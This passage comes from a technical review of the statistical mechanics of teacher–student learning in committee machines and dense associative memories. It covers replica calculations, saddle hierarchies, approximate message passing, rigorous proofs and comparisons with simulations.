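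For a single hidden unit, there are detailed results by Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*. The student has to recover the teacher's vector B, up to its sign, from the squares (B·x)². With both vectors of unit length, the loss per example is

[(w·x)² − (B·x)²]²/[0.01 + (B·x)²].

The teacher is always a global minimum with zero loss. Among students with no overlap with the teacher, Maillard and colleagues find a band of training losses that contains exponentially many local minima. The band narrows as α grows and disappears at α ≈ 7.5.

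The minima stop trapping gradient descent earlier than that. At α ≈ 2.8, the minima with the highest loss develop a downhill direction partly aligned with the teacher, and by α ≈ 4.4 even those with the lowest loss have such a direction. They are then saddles, but the count still includes them because it allows a vanishing fraction of negative eigenvalues, as long as the loss does not curve downwards exactly along the teacher's direction. At α = 6.5, the number of counted points still grows as exp(0.007N), although all of them are unstable.

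In simulations with N = 512, gradient descent got stuck at losses inside the predicted band, close to those of the most numerous minima. From random starting points, it began to succeed at about the α where typical minima become unstable. That α is well above one example per weight, which is enough in principle to identify the teacher, so the typical global minimiser is a poor predictor of where training ends here.

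These counts are annealed averages, which rare data sets can dominate, so a large average does not prove that a typical data set has many such minima. If the average goes to zero, however, a typical data set has none.

### A dense associative memory

An associative memory stores patterns and retrieves the one that best matches an incomplete or noisy input. The classical version, the Hopfield network, can store a number of patterns proportional to its number of neurons. Dense associative memories can store far more. In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, Thériault and Tantari (2025) studied a dense associative memory that also classifies its inputs. It is a Boltzmann machine in which at most one hidden unit is active at a time.

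The inputs x and the weight vectors w_j have length one in this model, so overlaps are plain inner products. Each hidden unit represents a cluster of inputs around the direction w_j. The model gives an input x with class y the probability

p(x, y) = Σ_j p_jy exp(β w_j·x)/Ω(β) + p_0y/Ω(0), with j = 1, …, K.

Here p_jy is the joint probability of cluster j and class y, and Ω(β) is the integral of exp(β w_j·x) over the unit sphere. The last term is a uniform background for inputs that fit no cluster. As in the restricted Boltzmann machine, β is a parameter of the student's own model of the data, and here it sets how sharp the clusters are.

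Suppose the data are K* patterns B_m with classes y_m. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood,

L = −(1/K*) Σ_m ln p(B_m, y_m).

Let σ_jm be the probability, according to the model, that pattern m belongs to cluster j:

σ_jm = p_jy exp(β w_j·B_m)/[Ω(β) p(B_m, y)], with y = y_m.

As a function of j, this is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The gradient of L with respect to w_j is −(β/K*) Σ_m σ_jm B_m. Since w_j can move only on the sphere, L is stationary when this gradient is parallel to w_j:

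w_j = w̄_j/|w̄_j|, w̄_j = Σ_m σ_jm B_m.

Each weight vector is therefore the mean of the patterns, weighted by the cluster probabilities and rescaled to length one. The gradient would also be parallel to w_j if the right-hand side had a minus sign, but such a point cannot be a minimum. The class probabilities p_jy obey a similar equation. Each is proportional to the sum of σ_jm over the patterns of class y, with factors that keep the total share of every cluster and every class at preset values.

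### The large-norm limit

In the teacher–student version, the patterns B_m are the teacher's weight vectors. To produce an example, the teacher picks a pattern at random and draws an input from the density proportional to exp(β* B_m·x), where β* is the teacher's inverse temperature. The student receives P such examples and samples its weights from the posterior distribution. Thériault and Tantari let N go to infinity with two ratios fixed:

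v = β*/N and γ = P/(K*N).

A large v means little noise in the data. The ratio γ is the number of examples per teacher weight, and equals α if both networks have the same width. The student's β stays much smaller than N.

The replica calculation then needs the integral of exp(r·x) over the unit sphere for a vector r whose length is proportional to N, say |r| = κN. Only the component u of x along r matters, which makes this the first example of the Laplace method again, with κ in place of a and u in place of R. The integrand is

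exp{N[κu + ½ ln(1 − u²)]}.

It is largest at κ = u/(1 − u²), and solving for u gives

u = ς(2κ), ς(x) = x/[1 + √(1 + x²)].

Inserting this value gives the large-norm limit of the integral:

Ω(κN)/Ω(0) ≈ exp[(N/2) η(2κ)], η(x) = √(1 + x²) − 1 − ln{[1 + √(1 + x²)]/2}.

The derivative of ln Ω with respect to |r| is the mean of u, which is ς(2κ).

For the teacher's clusters, κ = v, so the mean overlap between a noisy example and its source pattern is ς(2v), which is 0.41 at v = 0.5, 0.62 at v = 1 and 0.95 at v = 10.

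### The effective inverse temperature

We can now average over the noise in a single example. If its source is B_m, and w^a is the vector of the active hidden unit in replica a, the integrand is the exponential of r·x with

r = β*B_m + β Σ_a w^a.

Since β is much smaller than β*, the length of r is approximately β* + β Σ_a w^a·B_m. Dividing by the teacher's normaliser Ω(β*) and using the derivative of ln Ω, we get

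Ω(|r|)/Ω(β*) ≈ exp[β_eff Σ_a w^a·B_m], β_eff = β ς(2v).

The noisy examples have the same effect as clean patterns given to a student with a lower β, because an example from pattern B_m consists of ς(2v)B_m plus a random part nearly perpendicular to any given student vector. Its overlap with the student is therefore smaller than that of B_m by the factor ς(2v).

The first term that the approximation drops is of order β²/N, smaller than the term it keeps by a factor of about β/N. The overlap between two students would enter only through the dropped term, so the saddle-point equations of this model contain no variable like q.

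### The replica equations and their limits

Let R_jm be the typical overlap between the student's vector w_j and pattern B_m. For fixed patterns, the replica-symmetric equations are

R_jm = ς(2β_eff γ|x̄_j|) B_m·x̄_j/|x̄_j|, x̄_j = Σ_m σ_jm B_m.

The probabilities σ_jm now contain β_eff R_jm in the exponent instead of β w_j·B_m, and the equation for p_jy keeps its form. The factor ς(2β_eff γ|x̄_j|) comes from a second sphere integral. The posterior density of w_j is proportional to exp(Nβ_eff γ x̄_j·w_j), so individual students scatter around the direction of x̄_j, and their mean overlap with that direction is less than one.

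Compared with the stationarity conditions of the loss, these equations contain two extra effects, the scatter factor and the reduced β. Each disappears in a different limit:

| Limit | Scatter factor | Sharpness in σ_jm | Fixed points match |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ → ∞, v finite | 1 | β_eff | stationary points of an effective loss |
| v → ∞, γ finite | below 1 | β | no stationary points exactly |
| both → ∞ | 1 | β | stationary points of L |

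The scatter factor in the second row comes from the scatter between sampled students, which only more data can remove. Thériault and Tantari attribute the factor to chance differences in how often each pattern appears in the data, but it is present even when there is only one pattern and all the examples are identical. In that case, with one hidden unit and no background, the posterior is proportional to exp(βP w·B), and the mean overlap is ς(2βγ), which is 0.78 for β = 2 and γ = 1.

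The fixed points correspond to saddles as well as minima of the loss, which is not true for the zero-temperature equations. When γ is large, the free entropy divided by γ approaches −K* times the effective loss, and the entropy of the weights drops out, as it does at large α̂. This loss is evaluated on the K* clean patterns rather than the P noisy examples that the student receives. With a fixed number of patterns, it depends only on K*K overlaps and the class probabilities, so a large number of stationary points cannot have the same overlaps.

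### Why the effective loss is not the ordinary loss at β_eff

The effective loss has the same form as L, but with

Σ_j p_jy exp(β_eff w_j·x)/Ω(β) + p_0y/Ω(0)

in place of p(x, y). The exponent contains β_eff, while the normaliser still contains β, so this expression is not a probability distribution unless ς(2v) = 1. Without a background, Ω(β) is a common factor and does not affect the stationary points for a given β. They are then the same as those of the ordinary loss at β_eff.

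With a background, Ω(β) matters. If the background and a cluster have equal class weights, an input fits the cluster better only if

w_j·x > ln[Ω(β)/Ω(0)]/β_eff.

For images of 784 pixels, with β = 160 and β_eff = 40, the required overlap is 0.40, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary loss at β = 40. The effective loss therefore assigns many more unusual inputs to the background.

The normaliser also matters if we train β along with the weights. Thériault and Tantari treat ς(2v) as an adjustable constant ς for this purpose. Setting the derivative of the effective loss with respect to β to zero gives

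ς × (average of w_j·B_m over the assigned patterns) = ς(2β/N),

where the right-hand side is the function ς(x) at x = 2β/N. Suppose that the average overlap is 0.8 and N = 784. The ordinary loss, with ς = 1, would push β up to about 1,700. With ς = 0.25, β settles near 160 and β_eff near 40. A small ς therefore keeps the clusters broad during training.

### Two patterns and two hidden units

The simplest nontrivial case has two orthonormal patterns, one class, no background and two hidden units with equal weights. With unlimited data, the scatter factor is one. By symmetry, we can look for a solution in which the first unit has overlaps a and b with the two patterns and the second has overlaps b and a, with a² + b² = 1. The softmax gives the first unit weights proportional to exp(β_eff a) and exp(β_eff b), so the equations reduce to

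a/b = exp[β_eff(a − b)].

One solution always exists, a = b = 1/√2, where both units point midway between the patterns. To find out when the units separate, turn them away from this direction by an angle φ, one towards each pattern. The effective loss is then

L = constant − β_eff cos φ/√2 − ln cosh(β_eff sin φ/√2),

and for small φ it changes by (β_eff/4)(√2 − β_eff)φ². Below β_eff = √2 the shared solution is a minimum. Above √2, turning the units apart lowers the loss, while turning both the same way still raises it, so the shared solution is a saddle. The overlaps separate continuously:

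| β_eff | Overlap with own pattern | Overlap with other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Whether a student separates the patterns depends on the noise in its data. With β = 2, β_eff is 1.90 at v = 10, and the units specialise. At v = 1, β_eff is only 1.24, and both units stay on the shared direction no matter how many examples the student is trained on.

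### Why a small network's solution is a saddle in a larger one

The shared solution for two units is the solution for one unit with that unit duplicated. In the same way, duplicating a unit at any stationary point of a network with K hidden units gives a stationary point of the network with K + 1. The copy has the same weight vector as the original, and each has half of the original's class probabilities, so the distribution p(x, y) does not change. Each also has half the original σ_jm, which halves the length of the weighted sum w̄_j but keeps its direction, so normalisation gives the same weight vector.

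This works for the replica equations only when γ is infinite. At finite γ, halving |x̄_j| lowers the scatter factor, so the copies no longer satisfy the equations at the original overlaps.

In *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (2000) showed that the stationary points of a layered network reappear in a network with one more hidden unit, and connected these points with plateaus in learning. Thériault and Tantari extended the result to weight vectors on a sphere and to the teacher–student equations.

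To see whether the duplicated solution is stable, move the two copies by small equal amounts in opposite directions ±u, with u perpendicular to w_j. The loss falls if

β_eff Σ_m σ_jm (u·B_m)² > Σ_m σ_jm w_j·B_m,

where σ_jm refers to the original unit. The left side measures how much the cluster's patterns spread along u, and the right side how well they agree with the cluster's centre. For the two orthonormal patterns, the sums are 1 and √2, which again gives β_eff > √2. If the original solution was a minimum, moving both copies together still raises the loss, so the duplicated solution is a saddle.

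Thériault and Tantari prove the instability for β_eff large enough that each pattern belongs almost entirely to one cluster. The sums then hardly change as β_eff grows, and the left side eventually exceeds the right. A cluster with a single pattern is an exception because that pattern coincides with w_j and has no component along u, so separating the copies only raises the loss.

Unlike this saddle, the unspecialised state of a committee with three or more erf units can be metastable over a wide range of α̂. In the associative memory at large β_eff, gradient descent can separate the copies as soon as they differ slightly. The construction also does not apply to a committee with fixed output weights and fixed vector lengths, because a unit's contribution to the output cannot be halved.

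It does apply to ReLU networks with adjustable lengths, because two parallel units of half the length together produce the same output as the original unit. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Safran and colleagues that adding a few units turns poor minima into saddles. In Huang and colleagues' own runs with a 17-unit teacher, students with 18 hidden units still ended at separate nonzero error levels, while students with 19 had final errors concentrated near zero. They caution that some families of poor minima can survive in wider networks.

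### Tests on images

Thériault and Tantari tested both ideas, the effective loss and the duplication of units, on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 hidden units, they trained the associative memory with the ordinary loss at several fixed values of β, and with the effective loss while also training β:

| Training | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| β = 6 | 79% |
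| β = 10 | 85% |
| β = 14 | 89% |
| β = 18 | 91% |
| β trained, ς = 0.25 | 96% |

At low β, the learned weight vectors look like similar, blurred digits. At high β they are sharper, but many remain stuck as noise and contribute nothing to the classification. Training β with the ordinary loss does not help, because β rises so quickly that many vectors still get stuck. The effective loss slows this rise, and the vectors become much cleaner.

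The comparison does not isolate the effect of ς, because β is also trainable in the last row but not in the others. Accuracy was still rising at β = 18, so a larger fixed β might have exceeded 91 per cent. Thériault and Tantari chose ς by hand and know of no theoretical rule for choosing it. MNIST images do not come from a teacher with a known v, so ς is only a regulariser here, motivated by the theory.

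When all the weight vectors started close to the average image, they moved together at first and then split repeatedly, like the branches of a tree. We would expect this if training passes from one duplicated solution to the next. Thériault presents the hierarchy of saddles as an explanation of why training moves the weights through only a small part of the available space.

If a wide network behaves like a narrow one early in training, starting with the narrow one takes less computation. Thériault and Tantari did this with an existing algorithm, splitting steepest descent. It trains a small network, duplicates its hidden units, moves each pair of copies apart in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and resumes training. The direction comes from the same comparison of spread and agreement as the stability condition above. In the timing experiments, the algorithm duplicated every unit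 in each round until the network approached its final width.

They repeated the timing with ten random seeds on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Without splitting, training time grew in proportion to K. With splitting, it was almost constant over long ranges of K but rose between 1,500 and 1,625 units, where the algorithm needed one more round of duplication. Training time with splitting was therefore roughly proportional to the logarithm of K in the range they tested.

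This cannot continue for arbitrarily wide networks on an ordinary processor, because even one pass through the data at full width takes time proportional to K. The two methods reached similar accuracy, partly because Thériault and Tantari tuned the splitting runs to match the others. On Fashion-MNIST, splitting gave slightly higher accuracy and a similar saving in time, but a wide network was hardly more accurate than a narrow one, so there was less reason to train one.

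## Which assumptions does the derivation need, and which results are proved?

Two steps of the replica method, the continuation to n = 0 and the exchange of limits, have no general justification. *Fitting an ellipsoid to random points* (2023) calls the method "obviously non-rigorous" for these two reasons. Mathematicians therefore prove replica formulas by other methods. According to *Information limits and Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for spiked matrix models with structured noise* (2024), Guerra and Talagrand gave one of the first such proofs, for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a magnet. Proofs now exist for some neural networks too. The derivation also makes assumptions about the network, the data and the spread of the students, and each can fail independently.

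### The size and symmetry of the network

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues take N to infinity before K, so the number of overlaps stays fixed while they apply the Laplace method. They extend the argument heuristically to K growing as N^δ with δ < 1. The method breaks down when K is proportional to N.

The second limit, K → ∞, only simplifies the equations. The simpler equations do not reproduce some features of small committees, such as the continuous transition that Biehl and colleagues found for two erf units.

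Treating all hidden units alike excludes states in which only some student units have aligned with a particular teacher unit. This assumption fails when the output weights differ, because the units then specialise at different values of α. For two sign units with equal output weights, Aubin and colleagues looked for a fixed point with two different diagonal overlaps and found none.

Cross-overlaps of order 1/K keep the student's output the same size as the teacher's. This argument works for a soft committee with squared loss but not for a sign output, which has no size to match. In the Bayes-optimal case, another argument covers both. The overlap matrix q = q_d·1 + (q_a/K)·J has eigenvalues q_d and q_d + q_a. Since q is the covariance of the posterior mean weights and 1 − q is the remaining uncertainty, neither matrix can have a negative eigenvalue. Both q_d and q_d + q_a therefore lie between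 0 and 1, so the off-diagonal entries q_a/K are at most of order 1/K.

### What the student knows about the teacher

Fixing the length of the weight vectors also fixes how nonlinear the hidden units are. If the vectors have length s√N, an erf unit computes erf(su/√2), where u is the input for a vector of standard length. The average product of two units with overlap ρ between their directions is then

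k(ρ) = (2/π) arcsin[s²ρ/(1 + s²)].

For s = 1 the argument of the arcsine is ρ/2, as before. For large s it approaches ρ, and the erf unit becomes a sign unit. The slope of the arcsine at ρ = 1 rises from 0.58 at s = 1 to 7.1 at s = 10 and diverges as s grows. This divergence is why the error of a noise-free hard committee decays only as 1/α. If the student can adjust the lengths of its weight vectors, the calculation has the self-overlap as a further unknown and needs a penalty or prior to keep the integral over weights finite.

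The derivation also assumes that the student is given the teacher's output weights. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues justify this by noting that there are only K output weights, compared with NK weights in the first layer. Learning the output weights too would not change the entropy per weight for large N, but it would change the loss surface, for example by allowing the duplicated units described in the previous section.

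If the teacher has the same form as the student, a student with zero loss is guaranteed to exist. The replica method still works without this guarantee, but replica symmetry is then more doubtful. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks*, a committee with separate inputs cannot represent its teacher exactly. The replica-symmetric entropy turns negative at a finite α, so the calculation has to allow for replica symmetry breaking.

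### The data

The examples must be independent, or the average of Zⁿ does not split into P equal factors. The components of each input must also be uncorrelated with equal variance. If their covariance matrix is Ω, the hidden units' inputs have covariance wᵀΩw′/N, and the plain inner products no longer determine the error.

The inputs need not be Gaussian, because the central limit theorem makes their weighted sums at the hidden units approximately Gaussian when the input dimension is large. Aubin and colleagues note that their proof extends to inputs whose components are independent, with mean zero, variance one and a finite third moment.

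Standard techniques prove that the free entropy is nearly the same for almost every data set, as Pérez Ortiz and colleagues point out. But this does not imply that almost every pair of students has the same overlap, because the students for a given data set may fall into several clusters. Replica symmetry rules out such clusters, so it is a separate assumption.

### Replica symmetry breaking

To describe clusters, we divide the n replicas into groups of x replicas each. Two replicas in the same group have overlap q₁, and two in different groups have a smaller overlap q₀. The fraction of pairs within a group is (x − 1)/(n − 1), which becomes 1 − x as n goes to 0. In this limit x lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − x is the probability that two sampled students belong to the same cluster. For the matrix of overlaps, the small-n formula becomes

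ln det ≈ n {ln(1 − q₁) + (1/x) ln[1 + x(q₁ − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] + q₀/[1 − q₁ + x(q₁ − q₀)]}.

When q₁ = q₀, this is the replica-symmetric expression. Physicists call the version with two different values one-step replica symmetry breaking. Clusters can also contain smaller clusters.

In hard committees, replica symmetry breaking makes the transition inside the unspecialised state continuous and moves it to a smaller α. Ahr and colleagues suspected that it might do the same in their soft committee.

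The one-step formula supports this suspicion. Set R = q₀ = 0. At x = 1, two students never share a cluster, and the free entropy is the same for every q₁. The transition comes when a slightly smaller x first lowers the free entropy (the equilibrium state minimises it over x and q₁, another reversal caused by n → 0). This happens at the smallest value, over all q₁, of

α = [−ln(1 − q₁) − q₁]/[−ln(1 − y) − y/D₀],

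with D₀ = 1 + βV(0) and y = β[V(0) − V(q₁)]/D₀, where V(q) is the spread between students' outputs at overlap q. The results are:

| β | Replica-symmetric transition | One-step transition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 139 | 77 |
| 100 | 6.18 | 3.5 |

The probability 1 − x of sharing a cluster grows from zero, so the training error does not jump. As β goes to infinity, the one-step threshold falls to α = 1. This removes a contradiction in the replica-symmetric theory, in which unspecialised students formally fit more labels than they have weights.

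For ReLU committees, Afanah and Rosenow do not establish whether replica symmetry is stable. They compute second derivatives of the free energy with respect to R − S and q − p, but this only tests changes that affect all pairs of replicas equally. A full test has to vary the overlap of each pair separately, which gives the de Almeida–Thouless, or replicon, condition.

### Why the Bayes-optimal student escapes the problem

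In the Bayes-optimal case, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a sampled student. The overlap between student and teacher therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between two students, which is known as the Nishimori property.

The Nishimori property leads to a proof that the overlaps do not fluctuate. Suppose the student also receives a very noisy copy of the teacher's weights, with a small signal strength ε. The derivative of the free entropy with respect to ε is then a simple function of the average overlap with the teacher. Since the free entropy is convex in ε and nearly the same for every data set, its slope must also be nearly the same, except at isolated values of ε. Related arguments limit how much this overlap varies between students, and the Nishimori property implies the same result for the overlap between two students. A general Gibbs distribution has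 no such link between the two kinds of overlap, and the overlap between students can keep fluctuating.

The soft committee's Gibbs distribution is the exact posterior if the teacher's labels contain Gaussian noise of variance 1/β. If the labels are noise-free, the Gibbs distribution at finite β still assumes label noise, and R and q differ. For example, one solution at β = 10 had R = 0.5 and q = 0.26.

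The guarantee of replica symmetry also applies only to the full posterior. Students stuck in an unspecialised state are not interchangeable with the teacher, so replica symmetry can break among them even when the posterior is exact.

### A theorem for committee machines

Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula for Bayes-optimal committee machines, apart from one technical assumption. The label can be any function of the K hidden units' inputs, with or without randomness, so the theorem covers both hard and soft committees. K stays fixed while N and P grow in proportion. The average of ln Z/N then converges to

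sup_r inf_q {ψ(r) + (P/N) Ψ(q) − ½ Tr(rq)},

where q is the K × K overlap matrix and r its conjugate. The functions ψ and Ψ are the free entropies of two much smaller problems:

- For ψ(r), the student estimates the K teacher weights attached to a single input component. It observes them directly, with Gaussian noise and signal strength r.
- For Ψ(q), the student estimates the K inputs to the teacher's hidden units on a single example. It sees the label and already knows a part of these inputs, with covariance q.

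The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, teacher weights from a bounded range, a smooth, bounded output function with bounded derivatives, and a small amount of Gaussian noise added to the labels. Aubin and colleagues explain how to relax these conditions to allow Gaussian weights, sign units and, for discrete labels, no noise.

The proof connects the original problem to the two small ones through a parameter t. At t = 0 the student has the original data. As t increases, the labels depend less on the inputs and more on random numbers that are independent for each example, some of which the student knows. To make up for the lost information, the student receives noisy measurements of the teacher's weights, which become more precise as t increases. At t = 1 only the two small problems remain.

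The derivative of the free entropy along this path contains a term that depends on the difference between the actual overlap matrix Q and a function q(t), which we are free to choose. Aubin and colleagues set q(t) equal to the average of Q at each t. Because Q hardly fluctuates, this term vanishes for large N, leaving the replica formula. Keeping r constant along the path gives a lower bound on the free entropy, and choosing r(t) to satisfy the saddle-point condition at every t gives an upper bound with the same value.

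Aubin and colleagues use the unproved assumption to show that Q does not fluctuate. They assume that if each entry of the average of Q is differentiated with respect to the corresponding entry of the extra information the student gets about the hidden units' inputs, the sum of these derivatives is not negative. (The printed statement swaps the names of two functions, but the proof uses the assumption in this sense.) With one hidden unit, the sum has a single term, which cannot be negative because extra information cannot make the student's estimates worse. This is still true of extra information with several units, but it does not determine the sign of the sum. Aubin and colleagues stated the theorem without this assumption in their first version, from June 2018, and added it in a revision.

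The theorem proves the formula for the free entropy. It proves the overlaps, and hence the generalisation error, only if the student receives a tiny amount of extra information about the teacher. The thresholds for large committees need a further step, in which Aubin and colleagues insert the symmetric form of q into the formula and let K grow.

### Approximate message passing

The second part of the work by Aubin and colleagues is an algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP). For each input component it keeps an estimate of the K teacher weights and their uncertainty. One iteration has four steps:

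1. For each example, predict the inputs to the teacher's hidden units from the current weight estimates.
2. Compare the prediction with the label and compute how the label shifts it.
3. For each input component, combine the shifts from all examples into one noisy measurement of its K weights.
4. Update the estimate of these weights with the help of the prior.

The first and third steps also subtract correction terms. Each estimate influences the predictions later used to update it, so without the corrections the algorithm would count its own earlier estimate as new evidence.

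For large N, the overlap between AMP's estimate and the teacher follows a deterministic recursion called state evolution:

q_{t+1} = 2∇ψ(r_t), r_{t+1} = 2(P/N) ∇Ψ(q_t).

Setting the derivatives of the replica formula with respect to r and q to zero gives q = 2∇ψ(r) and r = 2(P/N) ∇Ψ(q). AMP's fixed points are therefore exactly the solutions of these saddle-point equations. Running AMP amounts to solving the equations by a recursion that starts from almost no overlap. With two hidden units and N = 10,000, the overlaps from ten AMP runs agreed closely with this recursion.

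### What the data determine and what the algorithm finds

The posterior is dominated by the solution with the largest free entropy, but AMP stops at the first stable solution it reaches. In a continuous transition the two coincide. In a discontinuous one, AMP can stay in the metastable state although the data already determine a better student. In examples per weight, Aubin and colleagues find:

| Committee of sign units | Transition in the posterior | Transition for AMP |
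|---|---|---|
| K = 2, Gaussian weights, specialisation | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| K = 2, binary weights, zero error | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| large K, Gaussian weights, specialisation | 7.65 | at least of order K |

For the soft committee, the iteration can get stuck at the unspecialised solution, q = 0. With noise-free labels and large K, each step replaces q by r/(1 + r), where r = αh(q)/[πV(q)]. When q is small, r is about 2.6αq², which is smaller than q if q is below about 0.38/α. At α = 5, any initial specialisation below about 0.08 therefore shrinks with each step.

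As in the theory of very noisy training, the algorithm can still succeed because K is finite. The unspecialised state becomes unstable at α ≈ 4πKV(0), or about 0.19K. This is the earlier limit of 4πK with β replaced by 1/V(0). For K = 100, AMP needs about 19 examples per weight, although the labels from one example per weight already determine the teacher.

Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that AMP is the best polynomial-time method for such problems, so another fast algorithm might succeed where AMP fails. Aubin and colleagues note that no other method did better in the Bayes-optimal models studied before theirs. They also conjecture that giving the student extra hidden units would not lower AMP's error.

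More recent work supports a similar gap for other algorithms. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained soft committees with K = 10 and N = 500 on noise-free labels. Gradient descent from random weights reached the specialised branch only at α ≈ 2.3 for ReLU units and α ≈ 2.5 for erf units, compared with α = 1 for the Bayes-optimal student. For AMP with erf units, the estimate of 0.19K gives 1.9 at K = 10, not far from the 2.5 for gradient descent, even though K = 10 is small for a large-K formula.

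### Realistic inputs

Images violate the assumption that inputs are Gaussian with independent components. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption for networks whose first layer is fixed. The hidden units compute fixed features of the input, and the student trains only the output weights. The teacher's features may differ from the student's, and all features may be correlated.

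For jointly Gaussian features and a convex loss and penalty, Loureiro and colleagues proved closed formulas for the training and generalisation errors. The proof rests on Gordon's comparison inequality, which relates a minimisation problem with a large random matrix to a simpler one with only two random vectors. The replica method gives the same formulas. They depend on the data only through the covariances of the features and the teacher's weights. For squared loss with a quadratic penalty,

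ε_t = ε_g/(1 + V)²,

which is the relation for a specialised soft committee as β → ∞, with V in place of βV.

Features of real images are not Gaussian, but Loureiro and colleagues conjecture that the same formulas hold for a wide class of data and features. Other researchers had proved parts of this conjecture, for example for Gaussian inputs and a layer of fixed random weights. To test it, Loureiro and colleagues trained students to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, using squared loss and weight decay. They estimated the covariances from the images and computed the learning curves without simulating any training. The predictions matched the measured curves for raw pixels, random erf features and a fixed wavelet-based transform. Loureiro and colleagues also show cases in which the Gaussian model's predictions differ from the real learning curves.

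With a convex loss, the saddle-point equations have a unique solution, so there is no specialisation transition. The features can come from a previously trained network, but the theorem does not cover how a first layer learns them.

### Proofs for non-convex losses

Proofs for a single unit do not require convexity. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved replica-symmetric formulas for a student with one weight vector that minimises a non-convex loss on Gaussian inputs. The vector may have a fixed length, so the setting includes a soft committee with K = 1. The formulas give the lowest training loss, the length of the minimiser and its overlap with the teacher.

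The proof first uses Gordon's inequality to show that the training loss cannot fall below the replica value. Vilucchio and colleagues then show that AMP converges to weights with exactly this loss when its starting point already has the predicted overlap with the teacher. Constructing such a starting point requires knowing the teacher, so the argument proves that these weights exist but does not provide a practical way to find them.

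The second half needs AMP to be stable, which means that a small random disturbance of the weights must shrink from one iteration to the next. We can compute the factor by which its squared length changes as an average, using the solution of the saddle-point equations. This factor must be below one, which is the replicon condition that physicists had derived as the limit of replica symmetry. Where the condition fails, the replica-symmetric formula is wrong, and a correct one must include replica symmetry breaking. The proof also needs a regularity condition on the loss.

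One application is regression on data with outliers, where the non-convex Tukey loss, which levels off for large errors, gave a lower estimation error than the convex Huber loss. Simulations agreed with the formulas.

The theorem does not cover networks with several hidden units, so the results of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues for committees that minimise a penalised loss rest on the replica method and on simulations. These results include the memorising branch and the jump in the best weight decay.

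## Do simulations and real training runs agree with the equations?

In each state, simulated students have overlaps and errors close to those the equations predict. The equations are less accurate about which state a training run ends in. Runs that start near the teacher reach the specialised state with roughly the amount of data at which the equations predict it exists, while runs from random weights often need much more.

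### What a fair test needs

The equations describe students drawn from the Gibbs distribution, so the most direct test is to draw such students on a computer. A Monte Carlo program proposes small random changes to the weights. It always accepts a change that lowers the training loss E, and it accepts one that raises E by ΔE with probability exp(−βΔE). An uphill move is then less likely than the reverse move by exactly the ratio of the two Gibbs probabilities, so the program leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged once it has reached it. Langevin dynamics does nearly the same with gradient steps and noise:

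w ← w − η∇E + √(2η/β) ξ,

where η is a small learning rate and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step.

The error alone is a weak check. At β = 10, a large erf committee has an error of 0.015 before it specialises and 0.009 just after, and ReLU students whose units point away from their teacher units do almost as well as specialised ones. We can distinguish these states by their overlaps. To measure the overlaps, we first have to pair the student's units with the teacher's, because they can match in any order.

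The starting point matters too, since a run can stay in a metastable state for longer than is practical to simulate. If a run from random weights and a "planted" run, which starts near the teacher, end with the same overlaps, both have probably reached equilibrium. If they end in different states, we can use each run to test one solution of the equations, but not to determine which solution is more probable. The runs should also be repeated at several values of N, because the predictions are for infinite N and the time to leave a metastable state should grow exponentially with N.

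### Monte Carlo runs with a few hundred weights

Biehl and colleagues simulated soft committees of erf units with N = 50 and β = 0.8. They let each run settle for 50,000 Monte Carlo steps and recorded the overlaps for another 50,000. For K = 2 they chose α̂ = 15 and α̂ = 40, on either side of the predicted transition at 23.7. In the noisy limit, the equations give R = S = 0.47 at α̂ = 15, and R = 0.82 and S = 0.16 at α̂ = 40. The histograms of the overlaps showed an unspecialised state below the transition and a specialised one above it.

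The runs for K = 4 used α̂ = 30 and α̂ = 60. A specialised committee with four units has three times as many non-matching pairs as matching ones, and the two parts of the histogram had this ratio. This supports the assumption that a single R and a single S describe the student. But the runs do not test metastability. The unspecialised state loses stability at about α̂ = 4πK, which is about 50 for K = 4, so it could no longer trap a run at α̂ = 60.

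Oostwal and colleagues looked for competing states in erf and ReLU committees with N = 50, K = 4 and β = 1. They started students with a slight bias towards one state or the other, because waiting for a run to visit every state would have taken too long. The overlaps settled after about 10,000 steps, and the researchers averaged them over the last 1,000 steps of 20 runs. When there was too little data for specialisation, every run became unspecialised regardless of its initial bias.

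At α = 24, the ReLU students settled into two states. In one, a few overlaps were large and positive, while in the other a considerable fraction were negative, as the equations predict for specialised and anti-specialised students. The two states had very similar errors for ReLU units and clearly different errors for erf units, also as predicted. Because the starting conditions favoured one state or the other, the runs confirm that both states exist but don't show which has the larger free entropy. They also give little information about the exact position of the transition, which Afanah and Rosenow's replica formula puts at α = 6.9 for ReLU units at β = 1, far below 24. That paper contains no simulations, so it doesn't directly test its low-noise threshold of α = 0.57.

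Schwarze and Hertz tested their replica-symmetric theory of the hard committee with binary weights, using N = 99, β = 2 and either 5 or 15 hidden units. The generalisation error of the unspecialised state agreed well with the theory, but its training error did not, which they took as a sign of replica symmetry breaking. At low temperature, the runs stayed in that state beyond the predicted transition, and they followed the jump only at higher temperatures.

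### Stochastic gradient descent at equal training error

Ahr and colleagues tested whether the equations also describe an algorithm used in practice. They trained soft committees with N = 150 and K = 10 by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 7,500 examples, so α = 5. At each step, they updated the weights using one randomly chosen example, then rescaled the weight vectors to length √N.

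This algorithm has a learning rate η but no β, and Ahr and colleagues found no relation between the two. They therefore eliminated β from the theory by taking the training and generalisation errors that the equations give for each β and plotting one against the other.

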